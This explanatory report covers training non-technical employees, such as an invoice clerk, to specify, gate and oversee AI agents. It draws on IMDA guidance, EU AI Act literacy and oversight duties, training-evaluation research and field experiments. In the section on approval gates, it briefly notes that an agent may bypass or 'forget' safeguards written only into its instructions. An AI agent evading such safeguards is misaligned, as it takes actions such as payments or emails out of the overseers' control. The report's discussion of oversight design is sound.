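# Training non-technical employees to specify and oversee AI agents

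## What an employee takes on when deploying an AI agent

An AI agent is software that acts through tools, such as by sending email, changing records or paying invoices, rather than only answering in text. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, there is no consensus on the exact definition. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Software agents that follow fixed rules are an old idea, but those now spreading through offices run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT.

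Because such a model accepts instructions in plain English, non-technical employees now do part of the work of setting up an agent that programmers used to do. These employees work in finance, HR, sales, care and other jobs outside software, data and security. They decide what the agent may do and sign off on what it has done. A deployment is an agent in regular use on real work, with real data and permissions. Anyone who trains these employees has to check whether the training improves the deployment.

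AI agents are already fairly common in organisations. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance. Of these managers, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. These percentages are shares of managers rather than firms, and the managers came from a research company's panel of experts. Listing agents on charts was most common in large firms and in technology and finance. But a firm can use agents without putting them on a chart, and two 2025 surveys that Wiles and colleagues cite put adoption of agents at 23% and 35% of organisations.

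### From instruction to effect

In a hypothetical case, an accounts clerk at a mid-sized firm sets up an agent to handle the firm's 400 monthly supplier invoices. The agent matches each invoice to its purchase order (the firm's record of what it ordered and at what price), emails the supplier if something is wrong, and prepares the payment. The clerk knows invoices well but has never written code.

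A supplier bills a firm for 120 chairs at £95 each, but the price on the order is £85. If the clerk had only a chatbot, she would paste in both documents and ask for help, and the chatbot would write a polite email querying the £1,200 difference. Nothing would happen until she copied the email into her mail program and sent it, so she would have a fair chance of noticing if the chatbot had got the order number wrong.

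The agent starts from a standing instruction, which the clerk wrote weeks ago, to query any price that differs from the order. The firm's software sends the model this instruction, the text of the invoice and a list of tools for looking up an order, sending an email and preparing a payment. The model outputs a structured request, in effect a completed form, with the name of a tool ("look up order") and the order number. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the search and returns the result to the model as more text. The prices differ, so the model next outputs a request to email the supplier, with the address, subject and message filled in. The software sends the email without anyone at the firm having read it.

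*How tool use works*, technical documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. The model requests an action it cannot perform itself, such as sending an email. Other software performs the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

Because ordinary software carries out the model's requests, an error in the model's text can take effect without the clerk copying or pasting anything, and IMDA warns that a mistake at one step can grow in later steps. But that software can also refuse a request, or hold it until a person has checked it.

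Commercial products already work much like this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software. The agent picks up unread email from a mailbox, extracts the details from each attached PDF, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice, which a human "agent supervisor" reviews. If the agent cannot identify the supplier, it stops, and the supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record. The software then blocks that record until a person clears it, because firms usually confirm a new supplier's bank account by telephone. Microsoft says the product does not match invoices to purchase orders, run approval flows or detect anomalies.

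The clerk's agent does more than that. It is closer to Heath Ledger, an agent that Wiles and colleagues imagine for a finance department. Heath Ledger matches invoices to orders, chases missing documents and schedules routine invoices for the next payment run, but it cannot release a payment until a manager signs.

### The employee's five jobs

In the *Fortune* opinion piece *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) argue that the employee has gone from simply using the agent to directing and overseeing it. For the clerk, this means five jobs.

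She has to define the task more precisely than "invoices". She could give the agent all 400, or only those from established suppliers that quote an order number, and she could keep credit notes and disputed bills for herself. Some work does not need an agent, and IMDA points out that fixed, rule-following software serves certain uses better.

Then she writes the specification, which states what the agent should achieve, within what limits, and when it must stop or ask. She might tell the agent to match every invoice to its order, query any difference in price, leave alone any supplier in dispute with the firm, and stop if a supplier's bank details have changed. Some tools start from such a document. IMDA reports that the payments company Ant International has been trialling an agent builder in which staff describe a goal in plain language, refine the steps with the software, and confirm the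 resulting procedure before the builder turns it into code.

Her third job is to set the scope and the approval gates. Scope means the tasks an agent may do and the data and tools it may use. The clerk's agent must read purchase orders but does not need to edit them. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide its own steps. An agent with many tools may still have to follow a strict procedure.

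An approval gate is a point where the system stops the agent until a person agrees to let it continue. It is easy to confuse with an instruction in the specification, such as "Ask me before you pay anyone", which a model can fail to follow. A gate is part of the surrounding software and holds the payment whatever the model produces. Writing about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises firms to enforce human approval through system controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its instructions.

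Gates can be dense or sparse. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement:

- a person approves every action;
- a person approves the significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment;
- a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or steps in when something fails;
- a person approves nothing in advance and may audit the record afterwards.

IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, including sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. On that view, the email about the chairs should have had the clerk's approval before it was sent, though she might assume that only payments need it.

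Her fourth job is to review the drafts that wait at the gates and some of the work that went through without a gate. Four hundred invoices a month is about twenty every working day, on top of her other work. Her fifth job is to stop the agent when it fails. She has to notice the failure, switch the agent off, and process invoices by hand until somebody has repaired it. IMDA warns that employees who have handed over a process may forget how to run it themselves. Oversight consists of watching, checking, correcting and, if necessary, stopping an agent.

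### What usually stays with IT and security

Employees who use an agent should carry only part of the responsibility for it. In IMDA's illustrative division of labour, senior leaders decide which uses the firm permits and what data agents may reach. Product teams (product managers, designers and engineers) design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security staff set the baseline protections and attack the system to find its weak points. Users, who have the fewest duties, should use the agent responsibly, attend the training, comply with policy and report faults.

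PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, comes close to this pattern. Its agents draft sections of internal reports. A named owner is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, and a technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. An engineering unit writes the instructions, chooses the model, configures the tools and handles updates. Subject specialists only have to review the drafts.

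The clerk's position is harder. She writes the instructions and decides where the gates go, which is part of the product team's job, but she lacks that team's background. A mid-sized firm may have no product team for her to ask.

The employee cannot set all of the agent's controls herself. In Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*, an administrator grants access to the mailbox and assigns the permission sets that determine which records and screens the agent can use. The default set covers only what invoice processing requires. Microsoft states that the system attributes every action the agent takes to the agent's own user account, so anyone who reads the records later can tell its work from a colleague's. IMDA offers firms the rule of thumb that a user should not be able to give an agent more access than the user has.

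In the Microsoft setup, only users with permission to configure the agent can turn it off. Other users can work on its tasks, for example by confirming its steps, correcting its drafts or giving it instructions. So a clerk who reads the drafts every day, and would probably be the first to see that something had gone wrong, may be unable to switch the agent off. It would help her to find out before the launch whether she can, and whom to call if she can't.

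### From a course to a result

Suppose the firm sends the clerk on a course. It wants a better deployment outcome, meaning a better result in real use, such as fewer wrong payments, fewer mistaken emails to suppliers, or less time taken to stop a faulty agent. Four links connect the course to that outcome.

The first link is knowledge. After the course, the clerk can say that a change in a supplier's bank details calls for a telephone call. The second is skill in a test, where she picks out the one invoice with altered details from thirty practice invoices. The third is behaviour at work, or what she does on the last Thursday of the month with sixty drafts in the queue. The last is the outcome of the deployment.

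Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. She may know the rule but fail to recognise a case of it. She may recognise one in an exercise, where she has time and expects a trick, but miss it at her desk. She may make the telephone call every time and see no drop in wrong payments, because most of them came from duplicate invoices. The outcome can also improve for reasons unrelated to her, such as IT narrowing the agent's permissions in the same month.

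These links adapt a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed around 1960, which sorts evidence about training into trainees' reactions, learning, behaviour and results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) separated what trainees know from what they can demonstrate during training, and pooled 34 studies to see how closely the measures are related. The correlations were weak, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Knowledge straight after training correlated with job performance at 0.11. Skill shown in training correlated with it at 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in how people performed at work. Knowledge and demonstrated skill also correlated at only 0.18. How much trainees had liked the course correlated with their later performance at just 0.07.

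Some of this weakness comes from how the outcomes were measured. A test on one part of a job will not predict a rating of the whole job, and Alliger and colleagues found higher correlations where both measures stayed close to what the course had taught. They also stress the role of the workplace, which may not leave room to apply a new skill. They could conclude almost nothing about the last link, since only three studies had related any other measure to results for the organisation. All of this research predates AI agents by decades, so it bears on how training works in general rather than on the clerk's course.

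Training does help on average. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) pooled a much larger body of research and found average effects of about 0.6 standard deviations on learning, behaviour and results. That is a respectable gain, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group to the edge of its top 27%. It is compatible with the earlier finding, because a course can improve a whole group's work even if test scores are a poor guide to who in the group improved. But the average for learning rests on 234 data points and the average for results on only 26, so most of the courses shown to have taught people something have no matching evidence on results. Industry figures from the 1990s, quoted by Alliger and colleagues, show that companies collected trainees' reactions to over 90% of their courses, tested learning in about a third, checked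 behaviour at work in about a tenth, and measured results in almost none.

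## What training is offered and what the law requires

The clerk's employer could build on an existing course. AI companies, governments and commercial training firms all teach people without a technical background to use AI, often for free. A common complaint is that these courses teach only prompting, which means wording a request so that a chatbot gives a good answer. Ferrazzi and Smith write in *Fortune* that most training has covered basics such as prompting and that most companies are not teaching anyone to direct an agent, but they give no figures. Ferrazzi also coaches executives on working with AI, so he has something to gain if the complaint is true. The published curricula are better evidence of what the courses cover.

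### Four courses compared

Anthropic offers a free AI Fluency course, which Stanford University IT's *AI Fluency* page recommends to beginners. The Australian Public Service has an AI training module for all its staff, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* (2024) explains to government agencies how to use it. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, offers three short courses to the public. The Knowledge Academy, a commercial firm, sells the course described in its *AI Agents Foundation and Practitioner (The Builders) Overview*.

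| Course | Length and audience | Main content | Closest it comes to controlling an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fluency (Stanford University IT) | About 4 hours; beginners | How AI works and fails, choosing work for it, prompting, judging its output | Lessons on delegating work and judging results |
| Public service module (Digital Transformation Agency) | 20 to 30 minutes; all staff | Basics of AI, its risks, responsible use | Deciding when generative AI is suitable |
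| Three short courses (National AI Centre) | Short online units; workers and small businesses | How AI works, business uses, responsible AI | Ethical, legal and policy questions over a system's life |
| AI Agents Foundation and Practitioner (The Knowledge Academy) | Commercial course with a practical lab; people who design and manage agents | Building and deploying agents | Transaction limits, approval checkpoints, access by role, audit trails |

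AI Fluency covers more than prompting. Rick Dakan of Ringling College and Joseph Feller of University College Cork developed its framework in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic writes that it shared their aim of getting people past "cool prompts". The framework has four skills. Delegation means deciding which work to give to AI, Description means explaining what you want, Discernment means judging what comes back, and Diligence means taking responsibility for how you use it. One lesson in Anthropic's published list is devoted to prompting techniques.

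Three of these skills resemble three of the clerk's five jobs: defining the task, writing the specification and reviewing the work. No lesson title mentions her other two jobs, which are setting permissions and approval gates, and stopping an agent that has gone wrong. According to Coursera's *AI Fluency* page, though, the course applies its four skills to three modes of working with AI, including "agency", which covers AI that a person sets up to act on their behalf.

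But even the skills that overlap work differently with an agent. One lesson covers the course's "Description-Discernment loop", in which a user asks for something, judges the answer and asks again in better words. In a chat, a bad first answer wastes a minute. The clerk, however, writes her specification once and the agent applies it to every incoming invoice, so it may send several suppliers a mistaken email before she can improve the wording.

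The Australian Public Service module barely covers prompting. APS Academy's *AI in government fundamentals* page says staff will learn the uses and risks of AI, feel confident about when generative AI is suitable, and apply their own judgement. The Digital Transformation Agency says the module omits instructions for specific technologies or platforms. Every agency can therefore use it, but it doesn't teach staff how to restrict an AI agent's access to a mailbox. The guidance dates from October 2024, when few public servants would have had AI agents.

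Lloyd (2025), in *AI training for one million Australians*, reported that the government would offer the National AI Centre's courses free to more than a million people through a public college in New South Wales. According to their descriptions, the courses explain in nontechnical terms how machines learn, teach strategies for using generative AI in routine business, and outline ethical and legal issues. The Centre also publishes *Test your scenario* (2026), a set of free one-hour discussion exercises about invented AI failures.

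On paper, the commercial course would suit the clerk best. Students define "critical action thresholds", such as a limit on the size of a payment, decide when an agent must pass a case to a person, and build approval checkpoints into its workflow. Then they deploy an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, try it on difficult customer cases and correct the failures they see. The course teaches scope and gates, which shows that trainers can turn these subjects into a syllabus. However, the company aims it at people who design and manage automated systems, and a finance clerk who has been told to "get the invoice agent going" may not think the title "The Builders" describes her.

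Four courses are too few to show what most courses do, but they suggest that the complaint is slightly inaccurate. The free general courses cover risk, judgement and responsibility at some length, but seem to lack practice in controlling software that takes actions. An employee could finish one of them with a sensible attitude to AI and still not know how a gate differs from an instruction to the model.

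The courses also don't assess how graduates perform in actual deployments. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to monitor completion rates and report them on request. AI Fluency does test learners, with a final assessment, and issues a certificate. An employer that wants to know whether graduates make fewer wrong payments would have to collect figures from its own deployments.

### What employers teach

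The complaint more accurately describes what employers provide. Dunham (2026), in *Why your AI training plan might already be outdated*, reports on research published in July 2026 by The Conference Board, a business research group. Its researcher Matt Rosenbaum interviewed executives at 35 companies about their AI training and surveyed nearly 1,300 workers about what they thought of it. Much of the training covered what a large language model is, how to write a prompt, and general AI literacy, but Rosenbaum saw much less on managing agents.

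He says this is partly because many companies do not give ordinary employees access to agents. Most people get a chatbot and a basic course in using it. This weakens the criticism somewhat. If the adoption surveys that Wiles and colleagues cite are roughly right, most employers in 2025 had no agents to train people for, and it was reasonable to teach employees to use the chatbots they had. It becomes a problem when a firm introduces an agent and assumes that its chatbot course is still enough.

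Rosenbaum also found executives who doubted that AI would change work much, and firms that rarely recognised new AI skills in performance reviews or pay. Many relied on their usual arrangement, in which the employer provides a library of courses and employees decide whether to take them. Rosenbaum thinks this works for optional development but fails when a whole workforce has to learn something quickly. He gives no percentage, referring only to "a lot of organizations", so his evidence shows a general tendency among employers but not how many of those using agents train anyone to run them.

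### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

In the European Union, employers share responsibility for their employees' AI training. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. The clerk's firm would be a deployer if it were in Germany. Article 4 gives both groups a duty concerning "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

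This duty began to apply on 2 February 2025 and originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, a November 2025 proposal would have replaced the mandatory duty. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology rules.

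The European Parliament and the Council compromised in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. They must take account of what those people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls this an obligation of means, which requires a real effort but not a particular result.

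In the preamble, the legislators say that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms. They also wanted AI literacy to be a strategic priority with or without the threat of sanctions. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

The softer form of Article 4 still binds employers in December 2026. National authorities were due to start supervising compliance on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Member states set the penalties for breaches, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines. They must consider whether a small firm can bear the cost.

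The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page, from the German regulator, states that the duty covers organisations of any size, contractors as well as staff, and ordinary chatbots as well as specialised systems. Firms do not need a standard course, an external certificate or an "AI officer". The regulator recommends that they record what they taught, for how long and to whom, and check from time to time whether the training met its objectives. Only a record of objectives met would show whether employees had learned to do their jobs, and the law does not require one. Earlier answers from the Commission, which the Spanish authority AESIA reproduces, explained that even the stricter original Article 4 did not require measuring what employees know.

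The clerk's firm could probably comply by giving a half-hour introduction to a colleague who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails. The same introduction would be harder to defend for the clerk, because the firm must consider the context of use, and hers includes preparing payments. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests three stages of training: basic concepts, the risks of the firm's own systems, and material for particular roles. Permissions and approval gates would fit in the third stage, but the suggested content is optional and does not mention them.

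### Trained overseers for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses that can seriously affect people's rights, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that between 5% and 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A firm's agent for ranking job applicants would very likely be classed as high-risk, but its agent for matching supplier invoices almost certainly would not.

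*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor each system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

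"Authority" is the most useful word in that list for anyone who designs training. A clerk who can spot a failing agent but lacks permission to turn it off, as can happen with Microsoft's invoice agent, has the competence to oversee it but not the authority, which no course can supply. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, from research on oversight, that an organisation has to designate its overseers deliberately and train them, and that they can intervene only if they both understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. Without that control, the paper warns, overseers are made responsible for harm that they cannot prevent.

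Article 26 does not specify training hours or an examination, so firms will have to decide what competence means. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisation chart proves they have oversight. A chart can show who is in charge of a recruitment agent, but not whether that person can tell a good shortlist from a bad one.

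Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out another weakness in how the Act divides the work, which is that the bias arises at the deployer, among people whose workload and routines the provider does not control. They also doubt that authorities could easily enforce the rule, since in many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have chosen. They want technical standards to draw on research about human behaviour and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

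The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus softened Article 4 but not the duty to assign overseers, who must still have the necessary competence according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

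If a provider puts a recruitment system on the market before the deadline, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The preamble to the European Union regulation extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so an employer could start using such a system in 2029 and still have no duty under Article 26. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to bring the systems they use into compliance. It is hard to predict how these rules will work for agents, because their makers update them often and somebody will have to decide which updates count as significant design changes.

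### Singapore's approach

Both of these EU duties fall on the organisation. Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI also assigns some duties to the person who uses the agent, such as attending training. The framework is guidance, not law, so an employee who skips the training answers to her employer rather than to a regulator. It is still closer to the clerk's situation than Article 4, because IMDA wrote it for agents and connects training with permissions, human approval and fault reporting.

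Australia's voluntary guidance covers AI in general. Its first step, as summarised in Greatest Good's *6 Steps to Safer AI*, is for the business to decide who is accountable.

### Does compulsory training help?

Supporters of a legal duty argue that it creates a minimum. *EU AI Act* (2026), a post by the German learning platform AI Campus, welcomes the decision to keep Article 4 and adjust it pragmatically. The platform offers free courses that help firms comply, so its approval is unsurprising, but Rosenbaum's interviews give the argument some independent support. If employers without a duty put courses in a library and wait for employees to find them, a duty to "take measures" may at least get the clerk some training before she switches on her agent. The duty should matter most in firms that would otherwise offer no training.

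Critics of compulsory training argue that it produces certificates rather than skill. According to *Formations IA* (2026), a French opinion piece in Journal du Net, many training companies use the threat of fines under the AI Act to create urgency, which damages the learning they claim to build. A firm that buys a course out of fear wants proof of attendance and will tend to choose the course that provides it fastest. Compulsory computer-security training, the nearest precedent, has done little to change how employees behave.

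Selling these certificates is strange, because the Bundesnetzagentur states that Article 4 does not require any. That points to a problem with the market as much as with the law. But the 2026 amendment has also made the critics' case somewhat stronger. Firms no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, so an attendance list is now closer to what the law requires than it was before.

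However, the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. If the clerk's agent paid a fraudster because she had never learned that a changed bank account might be a sign of fraud, a certificate from a general AI course would probably not help the firm much. Records showing that she had practised on altered invoices and caught them would help more.

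## Choosing which work to give to an agent

Before the clerk writes any instructions, she has to decide which invoice tasks to give the agent. Copying a total from a PDF is dull and easy to check. Accepting a supplier's new bank details takes no longer, but a mistake can send several months of payments to a fraudster.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers an economic theory that helps with this choice by treating production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, do it with help from AI, or leave it to AI as part of a "chain" of neighbouring steps that AI carries out from start to finish.

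Speeding up a single step of a process often saves little time. *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, by the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, gives the example of a process with ten steps of equal length, where doing one step twice as fast cuts the total time by only 5%. A firm saves more if AI takes over a chain of steps and nobody has to carry information from one program to the next. But the person who used to carry it might also have noticed that something was wrong, so the employee assigning the work has to decide where each chain should stop.

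### Four questions about each step

An employee should first ask whether she can check the agent's result with less effort than doing the work herself. Suppose she processes twenty invoices a day, and each takes six minutes by hand. If the agent shows her each invoice beside its order, she can compare them in two minutes and save 80 minutes a day. If she has to find both documents and a delivery note herself, each check takes five minutes, so she saves only 20 minutes a day and will be tempted to skip the checks.

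Firms often underestimate how much time employees will spend reviewing an agent's work. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 US companies about nearly 300 uses of AI, including many that were not agents. According to AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026), the obstacle that came up most often was having too much AI output to review. About 19% of the deployments produced no business value, and in roughly a quarter of those, reviewing the output had used up the time saved.

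Next, the clerk asks whether she can undo the action. Savine, in *How to build a missing AI Production Layer*, recommends a simple spreadsheet that sorts decisions into those a firm can reverse, such as a misrouted IT ticket, and "one-way doors", such as a wrongful dismissal. Savine counts anything that moves money without a controlled human check as a one-way door. Often the clerk can divide a step so that the agent does only the reversible part. For example, the agent could draft an email to a supplier and leave her to send it. Speed matters too. Savine warns that an automated pricing system can do serious damage within seconds, even though each price is easy to change back.

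She also needs to know how often exceptions occur, and she can count them. If 60 of last month's 400 invoices were credit notes, covered only part of a delivery or lacked an order number, an agent that passes such cases to her would interrupt her about three times a day, which may be acceptable. The greater danger is exceptions that the agent doesn't recognise. A fraudulent invoice with altered bank details, for example, is harder to spot than a missing order number because it is meant to look like all the others.

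The last consideration is who an error would harm and whether they would tell her. A supplier will complain if the firm underpays it, but has no reason to if it bills £95 for an £85 chair and receives the full amount. The problem is worse in recruitment, because an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never learn why and so can't point out the mistake.

The table applies these questions to the clerk's work. The answers are assumptions about her firm, and another firm might divide the work differently.

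| Step | Can she check it? | Can she undo it? | Exceptions | Who bears an error? | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy details from the invoice | Yes, against the PDF | Yes | Poor scans, unusual layouts | The firm, mostly in lost time | Agent |
| Match the invoice to an order | Yes, quickly | Yes, before payment | Part deliveries, missing order numbers | The firm or the supplier | Agent, for established suppliers |
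| Query a price by email | Yes, before sending | No, once sent | Price rises agreed by telephone | The supplier, and the firm's reputation | Agent drafts, clerk sends |
| Prepare a payment | Yes, against the matched order | Yes, until release | Duplicates, credit notes | The firm or the supplier | Agent prepares, manager releases |
| Accept new bank details | Only by calling a known number | Often not, once money has left | Rare but costly | The firm and the unpaid supplier | Person |
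| Settle a disputed bill | Hard, since it takes judgement | Partly | Almost every case | Both sides | Person |

An agent that follows this table does less than the clerk first imagined, but it may still save most of the time she expected to save, because nearly every invoice requires copying and matching. She can write the specification once she has settled this division of work.

### The startup experiment

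The four questions help employees rule out unsuitable work, but not find suitable work they haven't thought of. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) uses the term "mapping problem" for the task of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. It reports a field experiment on 515 high-growth startups that tested whether training helps with this task.

The startups took part in a virtual accelerator, a programme that helps young companies grow. In *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau reports that researchers randomly assigned 255 startups to the treated group and 260 to the control group. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits and tools from AI companies, and three hours of technical training a week, which included building agents.

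The groups differed in their weekly one-hour workshop. Control firms studied ordinary entrepreneurship cases, such as how to define an ideal customer. Treated firms studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, with before-and-after diagrams of the process.

One of these cases, FazeShift, is close to the clerk's job. It automates accounts receivable, the work of collecting money that customers owe. Nielsen describes the usual process as having eight steps, with clerks copying information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. In FazeShift's version, AI collects the records, reconciles them and sends the emails, while people deal only with the exceptions it flags. The safety of this long chain of steps depends on how reliably the software flags exceptions.

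Treated firms reported an average of 8.8 uses of AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. The additional uses were concentrated in product development and strategy. Treated firms also completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, a difference of 11 percentage points.

The experiment compared firms that had seen examples of reorganised work with firms that hadn't, and both groups had adopted AI. This makes it more relevant to training than Clark's (2026) headline in the newsletter *Import AI 452* suggests. The headline was about startups that adopt AI doing better than those that don't.

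### How firm the revenue result is

Treated firms also earned 1.9 times as much revenue as control firms. This is probably the least certain result. The abstract gives no margin of error, and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a fairly small number of successful firms raised the average considerably. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog commentary by thinkingaides drafted with AI, reports that 46.6% of treated firms had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of control firms, so the workshops do not seem to have helped more firms start earning. The difference came from how much some firms earned, and a typical firm should not expect to double its revenue.

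*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the researchers' preregistered plan, lists the number of AI uses as a primary outcome and revenue as a secondary one. It calls for capping financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles to limit the influence of extreme values. Another primary outcome, whether each firm still existed six months after the programme, could not yet be known when the paper appeared in March 2026.

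It is also unclear how the workshops raised revenue. Buteau reports an estimate that each additional use of AI increased revenue by 26%, but this assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by getting founders to use AI more. One of the cases was about Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its service from the first day and put off raising capital. A founder who copied that approach could earn money sooner without finding any new uses for AI.

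The 44% rise in uses is more certain, but it is based on founders' own weekly reports. The researchers explicitly encouraged treated founders every week to apply AI throughout their firms, which may have made them more inclined to report uses. To limit this problem, two reviewers independently checked each reported use and removed duplicates.

### Founders and ordinary employees

The gains did not differ detectably between founders with and without a technical background. This is encouraging for non-technical employees because it suggests that finding uses for AI depends more on seeing good examples than on programming ability. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that built a system to classify work, check compliance and price bids without hiring technical staff. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000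 during the programme.

Still, non-technical founders in an AI accelerator are not typical of people without a technical background. They chose to join, received hours of technical training every week, and may have had engineers as colleagues. An experiment of this size could also miss a moderate difference between technical and non-technical founders.

Founders can also rearrange their companies. The median team had four people, so a founder who saw the FazeShift case could change her own process the next day. To do the same, the clerk would need the agreement of her manager, IT and perhaps the auditors. A hotel services director in Anthropic's interviews said, "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work." If the clerk attends the same workshop but nobody with that authority does, she may return with good ideas she can't carry out.

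The experiment did not measure safety either. As thinkingaides points out, the researchers counted completed tasks but did not measure output quality or error rates. The commentary describes a firm that used an AI agent as a clinical affairs specialist to plan medical trials, apparently without an expert to check the plans. The researchers counted this as another use of AI. It is a poor choice by the four questions, because mistakes would be hard to detect and could harm patients.

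The workshops taught founders to find more uses for AI, but nobody knows whether the founders chose safe ones. An employer could copy the format by showing finance staff how other finance teams have divided up their work. It should also include cases in which a team decided against using an agent.

### When a short training went wrong

An older experiment gives a reason for caution. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 test of GPT-4, then the most capable model available, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The "jagged frontier" means that AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. GPT-4 answered questions in a chat window and took no actions, so the study is about using a chatbot rather than deploying an agent.

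About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 did it well. The others had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes that contained crucial details. Given the same material, GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion.

In each half, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short training in how to write prompts, with videos and documents. On the brand task, the results were:

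| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Average score for coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 only | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The trained consultants did worst, but they finished soonest, and graders who did not know the right answer rated their recommendations the most coherent. A manager reading these recommendations would have had trouble spotting the bad advice.

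In BCG's own account, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues write that the training covered the technology's limitations as well as prompting. Even consultants who had heard that GPT-4 could be wrong did not challenge its output. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

Overconfidence would explain why the trained group spent less time on the task, but the researchers raised this possibility without testing it. They could have started by measuring the consultants' confidence before and after the training.

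Both groups with GPT-4 clearly did worse than the group without it, but the gap between the trained and untrained users could also be due to chance. A gap that large would appear about one time in twelve even if the training had no effect, and researchers usually want that probability to be one in twenty or lower.

The training may also have worked as intended. On the shoe task, trained consultants produced slightly better work than untrained users of GPT-4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the training helped people get more out of the model, it would have improved their work when the model was right and worsened it when the model was wrong. Better prompts may also have made the wrong answers more persuasive. Many participants told BCG they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

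The consultants may also have taken a lesson in prompting as a sign that they were supposed to rely on the tool. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and more than one could be true. The results on both tasks best fit the idea that training amplified the effect of the model's output, good or bad, because overconfidence alone would not explain why trained consultants did better on the shoe task.

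### What has changed since 2023

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the failures to over-reliance on AI rather than ignorance of the task. The Digital Data Design Institute published it when the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026. Over-reliance explains why accuracy fell among people who used GPT-4, but not why it fell further in the trained group.

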